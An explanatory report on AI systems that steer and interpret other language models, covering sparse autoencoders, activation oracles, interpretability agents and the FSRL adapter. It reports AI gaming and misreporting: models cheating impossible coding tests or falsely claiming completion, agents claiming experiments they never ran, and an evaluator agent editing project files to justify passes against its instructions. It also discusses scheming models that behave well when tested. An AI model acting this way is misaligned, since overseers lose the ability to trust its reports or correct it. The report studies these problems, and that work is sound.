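# The "who steers the steerers" problem: trusting AI systems that control the internals of other AI systems

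## How one AI system comes to control the inside of another

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the prompt unchanged, along with the model's weights, the values that training fixed. Someone has to decide which numbers to alter and by how much, and researchers have begun to give that decision to a second AI system. This raises the "who steers the steerers" problem. The second system can change the first one's internals, which ordinary users cannot do, so people who wanted assurance about one AI system now need it about two. In this report, the target model is the model whose internals someone reads or changes, and a steering system is any AI system that chooses or applies the changes.

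### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called activations. A single number is rarely informative, because it may be high for several unrelated topics. A direction, which is a pattern of proportions across the whole list, is more informative. A direction that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept is called a feature.

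The idea that concepts lie along directions is a hypothesis with a good deal of experimental support. A related hypothesis is that a model stores more features than there are numbers in the list by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built on both ideas in *Scaling Monosemanticity* when they looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

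Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks an activation into a few active features and then rebuilds it. Write x for the activation. The encoder half gives each feature i a score fᵢ, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The decoder half owns one direction dᵢ per feature and adds the directions up in proportion to the scores:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

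Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation and b is a constant offset. In the simplest version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + β(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …). The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and β sets their relative weight. The network learns directions without being given a list of concepts, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

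Templeton and colleagues trained three of these dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature in the largest dictionary responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and a steering system that works through an SAE cannot detect what the SAE missed.

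### The steering formula

To steer, one picks a direction w and adds some amount of it to the activation:

x′ = x + λw

The number λ is the strength. The later layers then compute from x′ as if the model had arrived there by itself.

Suppose a model had only three numbers per token, the current activation were x = (2, 1, 0), and the direction for "Portuguese" were w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). We measure how much Portuguese the activation already contains by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 0×2 + 0.6×1 + 0.8×0 = 0.6. Steering with strength λ = 5 adds (0, 3, 4), so x′ = (2, 4, 4) and the reading for Portuguese becomes 0.6×4 + 0.8×4 = 5.6. The reading rises by exactly 5 because w has length one. A negative strength suppresses the concept. Applying λ = −0.6 to the original x gives (2, 0.64, −0.48), and the reading falls to zero.

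Steering has side effects even in an example this small. If a second feature, "politeness", has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), adding the Portuguese raises its reading from 2.0 to 4.4. The two directions overlap by 0.48, which at a strength of 5 produces the increase of 2.4. In a real model most overlaps are much smaller, but there are a great many features, and the side effects grow with λ.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, along a feature for Portuguese. When an English prompt asked the model to introduce itself in two sentences, it did so in Portuguese.

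A common way to find the direction without an SAE, described in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), is to record activations under two contrasting conditions and subtract one from the other. The same paper warns that too much strength can make the model less fluent or its output degenerate. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), people usually choose λ by trying a fixed set of values and keeping the one whose outputs score best with a human or AI judge, but even an exhaustive search can settle on a value that has no effect on new prompts.

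Instead of steering a model's internals, one could write "answer in Portuguese" in the prompt, and prompting still seems to work better for simply inserting a topic. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE features with good labels steer much better than earlier tests suggested, but not quite as well as prompts on AxBench, a standard benchmark for steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, its release of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, that it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. SAE steering has the advantage of recording every change as an amount of some feature, in a list that a person can at least in principle read.

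### Why people hand the work over

The dictionary that Tan and colleagues used has 131,072 features for a single layer. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year. At the same pace, the 34-million-feature dictionary would take roughly 280 working years.

A minute is not enough either. In one of Tan and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 was looking for the feature for cats and found a candidate that scored 32.92 on sentences about cats, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". The feature detected the letters c-a-t, which Claude Opus 5 discovered only because it wrote texts designed to catch that mistake. Over the whole benchmark, it compared about 80 candidate features per concept, using about 78 texts of its own.

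A feature that responds to the right texts may still fail to steer the model. Goodfire, in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that some features changed the model's behaviour reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. So each serious candidate needs testing at several strengths and on a range of prompts. Testing twenty candidates at eight strengths on twenty prompts produces 3,200 replies for someone to read, for one concept in one layer. People are unlikely to do this by hand for every behaviour they care about, and an AI system is the obvious substitute.

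### Three degrees of delegation

How much people give away varies a lot, and arguments about trust tend to go wrong when they treat all of it alike.

In the mildest arrangement, one AI system labels another's features and a person does the steering. In 2024 Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released a chat interface, since withdrawn, that let users turn features of Llama-3-8B up or down, using labels written by Anthropic's Claude. A wrong label can lead the user to the wrong feature, but the user still chooses the strength, reads the reply and can notice if it is odd.

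A trained policy goes further, using a learned rule that takes in the current activation and outputs a new change at every token. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small network called FSRL to raise or lower SAE features in this way. People choose what the policy is trained to achieve and can study its changes later, but they cannot approve each one as it happens, because a reply of a few hundred tokens involves a few hundred interventions, each on dozens of features.

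A steering agent is a steering system built on a language model that picks its own tools and experiments, so people delegate the investigation to it as well. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes an agent, not yet built, that would take a doctor's complaint about a medical model, diagnose the fault, choose an editing tool and change the model permanently. The doctor would still approve the edit, but the diagnosis, the alternatives and the forecast of side effects would all come from the agent, so the approval would be only as reliable as that information.

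Parts of such an agent already exist. The agents in Tan and colleagues' benchmark search a dictionary and run their own experiments, though a fixed program applies the steering. *COLD-Steer* (2026) cites several earlier projects that trained language models to inspect and steer another language model's activations.

### What the second system brings with it

People look inside a target model because they cannot tell from its outputs what it is really aiming at, whether its picture of the situation is right, or whether it will behave tomorrow as it did in testing. A steering system needs a goal, an accurate view of its target and reliable behaviour, so the same three doubts apply to it. If it is itself a language model that came out of similar training, the people in charge are answering their doubts about one model by relying on another whose goal, accuracy and reliability they have not established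 either.

Using one AI system to steer another may even leave people worse off than before. A fault in the target produces some bad answers, but a fault in the steering system changes how the target produces its answers while the steering is on, or permanently if the system edits the weights. It can also make the evidence unreliable, because anyone who later inspects the target is looking at a model that the steering system has altered, and may be relying on labels that an AI system wrote.

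There are decent replies to this. A steering system can be far simpler than its target: the FSRL network is a single layer whose entire output is a list of feature changes. Its job is also narrower than the target's, and checking a proposed change may be easier than finding it. These points carry real weight for a small trained policy. They carry much less for a steering agent, which needs a general-purpose language model precisely because nobody could write down in advance what diagnosing a fault involves. (Whether each overseer then needs an overseer of its own, without end, is a further argument.)

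### Mistaken or misaligned

A steering system may be untrustworthy in two ways. It may be mistaken, meaning it pursues the goal people gave it but gets something wrong, or it may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a different goal. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a closely related distinction. They distinguish sabotage by a scheming agent, which covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, from undetected systematic errors in the work of an agent that is not scheming. They argue that the errors alone could lead people to confidently deploy a dangerous system. Their paper is about using AI agents for alignment research in general, so applying the argument to steering is a small extrapolation.

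There is direct evidence that a steering system can be mistaken. Tan and colleagues scored each feature the agents chose by how much more of the concept appeared in steered replies than in the higher-scoring of two baselines, unsteered replies and replies steered in a random direction. The best of ten agents scored 31.47 out of 100, while reference features selected by human experts scored 57.75. The best agent came much closer to the reference on telling the right texts from the wrong ones, scoring 92.91 against 98.92, so an agent can look competent at identifying a concept in text and still fail at steering with it. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to find a feature for clinical symptoms. The feature it chose activated strongly, at 70.25, on a medical history that contained no symptoms, and GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report. When the model was steered with that feature, it answered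 a request for a self-introduction with a rambling patient history. This failure can be explained without assuming a hidden motive. The benchmark covers only twenty concepts in one fairly small model, and an AI judge did the rating.

A hidden motive could leave the same record as a mistake. Barez gives the example of a component that seems to detect a patient's age but actually detects risk factors. Removing it to correct an age bias would also remove legitimate risk assessment. The log of that edit would be the same whether the system had misunderstood the component or had intended to remove the risk assessment. The remedies are different, however. Better instruments, repeated measurement and a second opinion from a system that makes different errors all help against mistakes. Good test results are weaker evidence when the system may have another objective, because such a system could behave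 well whenever it recognised a test.

In practice, an honest mistake is harder to tell from misalignment than the definitions suggest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Even a well-intentioned system's remaining mistakes would therefore collect where people are least likely to look, which from outside resembles concealment. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own measurements, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. The researchers do not count this behaviour as scheming in itself, but it is misaligned by the definition used here, because the agent was supposed to solve the problem and instead tried to look as if it had. A steering agent that behaved this way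 would report successful repairs that never happened. A third possibility is that the system does exactly what people trained it to do, but they trained it on the wrong thing.

How accurately can one AI system read the activations of another, and who would notice a misreading? What does a steering system's training reward? When a change produces the behaviour people wanted, how much have they learned about what causes that behaviour? Could any test distinguish a mistaken steering system from a misaligned one, and would the result still be valid if the tester were also an AI? Once AI systems do most of the work, which parts can a person still check?

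## How AI systems read the internals of other models, and how they misread them

Steering a model sensibly requires knowing what its activations represent. Some AI systems label features in advance, others answer questions about particular activations, and agents run experiments on the target model's parts. The more ambitious methods give more useful answers, but those answers are harder for people to check.

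### Automatic labels

Bills and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model could describe what individual neurons in another language model respond to, and Paulo and colleagues later applied the idea to millions of features. That early work is now mostly of historical interest, but the basic method is still used. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version. A program collects the passages of web text that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model reads them and writes a short description of the feature. Another model, the simulator, uses only this description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each token of new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

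The feature from the previous section detected the letters c-a-t. Suppose a labeller calls it "cats", and the test passage is "The cat sniffed catalytic converters". The real activations might be (0, 8, 0, 6, 0). A simulator using that label predicts (0, 9, 0, 0, 0), and the correlation is about 0.75, a fairly high score for a wrong label. If the passage mentions a cat but nothing catalytic, the real activations are (0, 8, 0, 0, 0) and the correlation is 1. So the score depends heavily on whether the test passages include cases where the label fails. The score also ignores scale. Predicting 90 instead of 9 would have given the same correlation, so a high score doesn't indicate how strong a steering change should be.

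The labels given to a model's internal concepts can be odd. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a hidden system message indicated that the user was male, and the user then asked about hormonal imbalances. One of the relevant concepts inside the model was labeled "the name 'Luis' in various contexts (e.g., people, places, events)", although the name did not appear in the message. Plausibly, the concept represents something like "male", and the passages that activated it most strongly happened to contain that name. If so, a steering system that trusted the label would miss this concept when looking for gender, or would change the model's representation of the user when trying to change only a name.

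### Models that answer questions about activations

A label stays the same whatever the target model is doing. Researchers train a second language model, called a decoder, to find out what the target model is representing at a particular moment, such as whether it currently represents its user as a woman. The decoder takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

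LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, set the pattern for later methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes LatentQA's training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model a known attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with a question and answer about that attribute. The researchers record the target's activations as it processes the prompt, then train a decoder to produce the written answer from the activations and the question.

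The prompt therefore determines which of the decoder's answers count as correct. This is a safe assumption for pirate talk, but much less safe in the cases people worry about most, where a model's goal differs from what its prompt says, because the training data contains no right answer for those cases. The review lists generalisation beyond the training examples as one of LatentQA's open problems.

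*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint, and leaves the method out of its comparisons because a broken baseline would have made its own result look better. The same paper tried a cruder technique that requires no training and inserts averaged activations from a scientific abstract into a new prompt for the same model. The activations contained information about the abstract's topic, but whether it appeared in the output depended on the wording of the prompt. The model replied that the document was empty when asked for its topic, but its output did carry information about the topic when the prompt was the opening of an abstract to continue.

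Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took the LatentQA approach and made the training much more varied. Their oracle receives the number of a layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, it adds one activation from the target to its own:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the target's activation, h is the oracle's own activation at that position, and the double bars mean length. If h has length 10, then v = (3, 4) and v = (30, 40) both add (6, 8), because the formula keeps v's direction and discards its length. The oracle can therefore identify the dominant concepts in an activation but not its overall size.

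The training set had about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about system prompts, others were yes-or-no questions about the text (such as whether a review was positive), and the rest asked the oracle to predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. The prediction examples need no labels, so researchers can produce as many as they like. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end GPU.

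To score the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models would each help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test where the target model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. But Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that didn't use the model's internals did better than the oracle.

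A decoder's correct answers can also be hard to interpret, because activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them. The decoder could recover that text and then answer as any reader of the prompt would. Researchers call this text inversion. Such an answer may be correct, but people could have learned the same thing from the prompt.

Li and colleagues designed a test to rule this out, and Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt it. They trained target models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each target a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracle a question such as what that person's favourite food was. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so inverting it doesn't help. The oracles for open models got about 14% right, up from about 5% without training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. It's hard to know how bad these scores are, because a wrong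 answer could reflect a problem with either the oracle or the target. The targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but fell to nearly chance on yes-or-no versions, so some of the facts may never have been in the activations in readable form.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness among the problems with current oracles, and says text inversion makes them hard to evaluate. It proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection, but claims only that these changes partly alleviate the problems.

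### Forcing the answer through sixteen concepts

An oracle's answer comes with no working that a person could inspect. Huang and colleagues tried to supply some by splitting the reader in two. An encoder looks at the target's activation a at each token, scores it against a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and keeps only the sixteen highest scores:

a′ = E · Top16(W·a + b)

W holds one direction per concept, b is an offset, and E turns the surviving scores back into a list of numbers that a language model can use. A decoder receives a′ and a question but not the original activation, so all its information about the target comes through the sixteen concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to a particular answer. Huang and colleagues call the encoder-decoder pair a Predictive Concept Decoder.

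The encoder and decoder were first trained on web text cut into stretches of sixteen tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed two consecutive stretches, and the decoder had to predict the third from the concepts active in the second. The encoder was then frozen, and the decoder was trained on questions about what the target assumed about its user. With enough training text, the decoder matched LatentQA on these questions, even though LatentQA had access to the whole activation.

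The restriction sometimes reduced accuracy on harder questions. Huang and colleagues collected prompts that tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked each decoder what the assistant was thinking about. For one kind of trick, the sixteen-concept version recognised the harmful request half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For another, removing the restriction more than tripled the success rate, so the sixteen concepts had been leaving out information the decoder needed.

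They also gave Llama a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about a large prime number, then asked both Llama and the decoders whether Llama was using a shortcut. Llama tended to answer that it had used clever mathematics, while the decoders reported the shortcut far more often. This is good evidence that a model's own account can be false, but weaker evidence that the decoders had read Llama's reasoning, because the shortcut was in the message whose activations they received. One LatentQA reply said that the answer had been given in the question and quoted a number, which looks a lot like text inversion.

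The design's main attraction is that people can audit it. When Llama refused fifty harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety. But when the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues checked the concepts and found a relevant one among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. They count this as independent support because the concept labels came from a separate process.

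It is fairly weak support. The concept's label covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts and responsibility, and a concept that broad might be active on many requests that Llama would happily answer. The natural comparison is how often it appears when there is no refusal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it's difficult to design an experiment that tests why a refusal occurred. Their other example is stronger. Llama often claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and concepts to do with dates were active in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, so in this case there was evidence from outside the reading. (What a successful intervention proves is a separate matter.)

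A person can read sixteen labels, but the limit applies to each token, so a twenty-token message can produce up to 320 entries, some with labels like the one about Luis.

### Agents that design their own experiments

Decoders answer from the activations they receive, while an agent can gather more evidence. Rott Shaham and colleagues built an early example of such an agent in 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines what it means for one to get the right answer.

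Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, explains circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that each do a particular job. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a few are MLPs, which process each position separately. Human researchers had already found the circuits and published an explanation of each that grouped its components by function.

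| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Complete a date range with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
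| Coloured objects | Name the colour of an object mentioned earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recall what is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent gets twenty example prompts and one component to explain. It can see which tokens an attention head attends to, translate the component's output into the words it makes more likely, and replace that output with the output from a different prompt to see how the model's prediction changes. After each round, it writes several hypotheses and proposes experiments to distinguish between them, often using its own prompts. In the IOI task, it tested whether a head responded only to giving by writing sentences in which people talked to each other instead. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Once every component had a description, Claude sorted the components into groups.

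Haklay and colleagues compared the results with the published explanations in several ways. GPT-5, acting as a judge, matched the agent's description of each component, and of each group of components, to one of the experts' descriptions. A separate calculation, which needed no judge, measured how closely the agent's grouping matched the experts'. The agent did well by these measures, though not perfectly. So did a much simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that being able to run experiments makes an agent better at reading models.

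The experts could be wrong, in which case an agent would lose marks for a correct answer. The published account of the Pythia circuit describes one head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

A more serious problem was that the agent may have already known the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. This hadn't been apparent from the agent's ordinary work, because Claude didn't mention recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terminology, and they contained mistakes. For other circuits, Claude could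 sometimes guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. Even random matching would be right about half the time for the greater-than circuit, which has only two expert groups.

To find out how much Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. Performance on IOI hardly fell until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially, so memory can't explain all of Claude's performance. At lower noise levels, Claude may have been relying on memory or may still have been able to detect the pattern in the results.

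They also proposed a score that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads in the same group should be closer to each other by this measure than to heads in other groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. For entity tracking, the agent's groups averaged −0.13 and the experts' scored 0.17. The agent did worse by this measure than in the comparison with published explanations. However, the score only tests whether the right heads are grouped together, so it can't detect when the agent has described a correct group wrongly.

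Researchers can also avoid memorised answers by testing agents on circuits with no published explanations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small models that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so every component's role was known. They left out the IOI models because of the memorisation risk. Their agent had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what it did and work out the overall task.

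The best language model for each part got 79% of the roles and 83% of the tasks right. The most common role accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so guessing that role every time would have scored 44%. A steering agent would act on the written descriptions, for which the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. These circuits also average only about two components each. On a circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B, which was not designed to be easy to explain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of ten components correctly.

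Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models' hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed. More of the failures came when the agent had to test a hypothesis and wrote an incomplete plan, ran code that crashed, or never resolved the question. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error. An agent like this will often have a plausible explanation, and people need to know whether the agent tested it.

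### Checking whether the experiments happened

MechEvalAgent is an AI system that tries to answer that question by running the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and applied it to thirty interpretability projects. AI agents had produced twenty of these, of which ten replicated known results and ten investigated open questions. Human researchers had published the other ten projects.

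It checks coherence by comparing the plan, code, results and conclusions with each other. To check reproducibility, it runs the code, and a fresh session then tries to repeat the work without seeing the original report, so that the session can't copy the conclusions. To check generalisability, it looks for another model, new data or a related task on which the finding should hold, and tests the finding there.

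Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item and 80% failed at least one coherence item. Many of these faults were mundane, such as missing packages, mismatched array sizes or results without error bars, and the human projects had them too. Some were much worse. In one replication of the IOI circuit, the research agent's report said that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, when the circuit it had identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but disabling that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third reported a score of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first twenty examples. (On the full dataset the score was 0.72, so the shortcut hadn't even helped.)

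In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed no sign of any. An ablation switches off a component to see what stops working, so it is often the main evidence that a reading is right. He also described a "validation" step that only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started with. Someone who read only the agents' reports would have been unlikely to catch either problem.

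Bai and colleagues had human experts fill in the same checklists. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they didn't. The second number needs some caution because MechEvalAgent examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, whereas each project had one human reviewer. The reviewers had also co-written the paper, and some disagreements were about what a checklist item meant. The evidence that running the code helps is stronger. Versions of the evaluator that couldn't run it agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, compared with over 80% for the full system.

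In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and sometimes played down negative evidence. When told to copy code exactly and rerun it, it occasionally altered the copy. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files, tracked every change and tightened the prompts. They say these measures nearly solved the problem. Tan admitted in his talk that the team didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

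### Asking the target to explain itself

All these readers treat the target model as a passive object. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose having the model help people understand it. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with a person, infers what that person understands, and adapts its explanations accordingly. The aim is for people to keep up with models that may learn things no human knows.

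The proposal assumes that the model is willing to cooperate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They say that the approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model and that methods which inspect the internals directly may suit safety-critical uses better. A cooperative model can also be wrong about itself. When Llama attributed an answer it had been given to clever mathematics, it may have been producing the sort of explanation people usually give, without intending to mislead.

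For models that might be deceptive, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question the model while they switch off connections or amplify activations inside it. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the evidence researchers were gathering as it spoke. Kim and colleagues compare this to an interrogation in which investigators can check the suspect's claims against physical evidence.

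The comparison works only if the investigators can read the physical evidence without the suspect's help. If an AI decoder with a 21% hit rate reads it for them, a contradiction between the model's story and the reading could easily be the decoder's mistake. The surgery might also damage the model's ability to describe itself, in which case researchers could infer little about its honesty from an incoherent answer. The approach still seems worth trying because a contradiction gives researchers something specific to investigate, but Kim and colleagues present it as a direction for research and report no experiments.

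### What a reading can certify

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Kim's co-authors, has argued that interpretability won't reliably show that a model is free of deception. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but proving that something is absent from a network is far harder, because they might have missed it. It isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule out deception. Nanda thinks interpretability should be one of several imperfect defences, alongside methods that study only a model's behaviour.

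One response is that a good enough explanation could replace the model, though current tools are a long way from providing one. If researchers understood 99.9% of what a model computes, they could run only that part, which would remove any deception hidden in the rest. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, however, left much of the activations unexplained. Even 99.9% might not be enough, because what researchers currently call understanding may be too loose. A feature may not mean quite what its label says, and the exact strength of its activation can carry information that the label leaves out. A stricter standard of understanding might close those gaps, but thousands of small mechanisms that each make sense alone could still add up to something nobody anticipated.

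A reading can be useful even if it certifies nothing. As an invented example, suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a reader raises an alarm on 60% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. After an alarm, the probability of deception rises from 10% to 40%, which is easily enough to justify a closer look. If the reader raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 5%, which is useful to know but not enough to justify deploying a dangerous system. Suppose a second reader with the same error rates also raises no alarm. The probability then falls to about 2% if the two readers' mistakes are independent, but stays at about 5% if they make the same mistakes.

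This reply seems right, and it's compatible with Nanda's argument, which is about certainty. But it requires people to have some idea of the error rates, which have to come mostly from models in which researchers planted a secret or a fault. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their own test models differ from ordinary ones in only a few narrow ways, whereas realistic training changes a model in many ways at once. A reader could do well on planted secrets and still miss deception that arises by itself. If so, a report that finds no deception would be much weaker evidence of honesty than the calculation suggests.

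## What the steering system aims at

A steering system that read its target perfectly would still need a goal. People can't install their intentions in it directly, so they give it a loss to minimise, a reward to maximise or written instructions, and hope that a system that does well by that standard will also do what they wanted. The steering system therefore poses the same alignment problem that it was supposed to help with.

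*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy a system learns from. In the paper's account, a proxy combines a way of scoring behaviour with a choice of situations in which to score it, and either can be at fault. A cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass, even if the scoring is right. The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Without any deception, the car can improve its average score by predicting routine movements on wide roads more precisely while getting worse at rare hazards, because the hazards hardly affect the average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps, so a proxy that was good enough for a weak system may not be good enough for a stronger one.

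The clearest example in steering is FSRL, the small network from the opening section that raises and lowers SAE features.

### How FSRL works

Ferrao and colleagues used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B below). They froze each model and its SAE and trained only an adapter, which takes in the activation at layer 12. For every feature i, the adapter computes a number zᵢ from the activation and turns it into a change vᵢ:

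vᵢ = sign(zᵢ) · max(|zᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

Training also sets the threshold τᵢ. Suppose every threshold is 0.5, and the adapter computes 2.0 for a feature about bullet points, −0.3 for one about France and −1.2 for one about flattery. The changes to the features' scores are then +1.5 for bullet points, 0 for France and −0.7 for flattery. A score can't go below zero, so if the flattery score were 0.4, it would fall by only 0.4. The SAE's decoder converts the changes into a correction to the activation. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct passes through unchanged.

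A penalty on the changes keeps the number of changed features small. On average, the finished adapter changed 58 of about 16,000 features per token in the 9B model and 95 of about 65,000 in the 2B model.

The training data, UltraFeedback, consists of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. In the version Ferrao and colleagues used, the annotations came from a reward model, a network that scores responses, so the adapter didn't learn directly from human judgements. The loss comes from a method called SimPO:

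loss = −log σ(10 × (p − r) − 5)

Here p is the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to the preferred response, r is the same average for the rejected response, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When p and r are equal, the loss is about 5.0. The loss falls as p rises relative to r, but the −5 keeps it high until p exceeds r by a clear margin.

This formula compares the probabilities of two existing texts and doesn't depend on what the model itself writes, so an adapter can lower the loss while ruining the model's replies.

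### A lower loss and worse replies

This is close to what happened. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, MMLU tests general knowledge, and the win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a reference reply, corrected for length.

| Model | Version | Preference loss | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Unsteered | 6.09 | 75.73 | 61.02 | 33.86 | 34.71 |
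| 9B | Fully fine-tuned | 2.74 | 77.78 | 59.4 | 58.24 | – |
| 9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00 | 62.08 | 43.69 | 0.20 |
| 9B | FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 18.57 | 62.80 | 40.49 | 5.57 |
| 2B | Unsteered | 6.99 | 53.45 | 55.77 | 30.11 | 8.48 |
| 2B | Fully fine-tuned | 2.19 | 4.40 | 61.35 | 50.28 | – |
| 2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05 | 56.10 | 41.95 | 0.98 |
| 2B | FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 60.13 | 42.34 | 2.93 |

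At 9B, FSRL had a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. But steering reduced the model's mathematics score from 75.73 to zero, and the judge almost never preferred the steered model's replies. When Ferrao and colleagues asked for famous actors who had started on Broadway, one steered reply began "Here'sanextensivelist" and continued, mostly without spaces, with a garbled list of names and dates.

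Someone who checked only knowledge and truthfulness would probably have approved the 9B adapter, since MMLU rose by almost ten points and TruthfulQA by one. This version of TruthfulQA scores the probabilities a model gives to listed answers, so a model can do well without being able to write a readable sentence.

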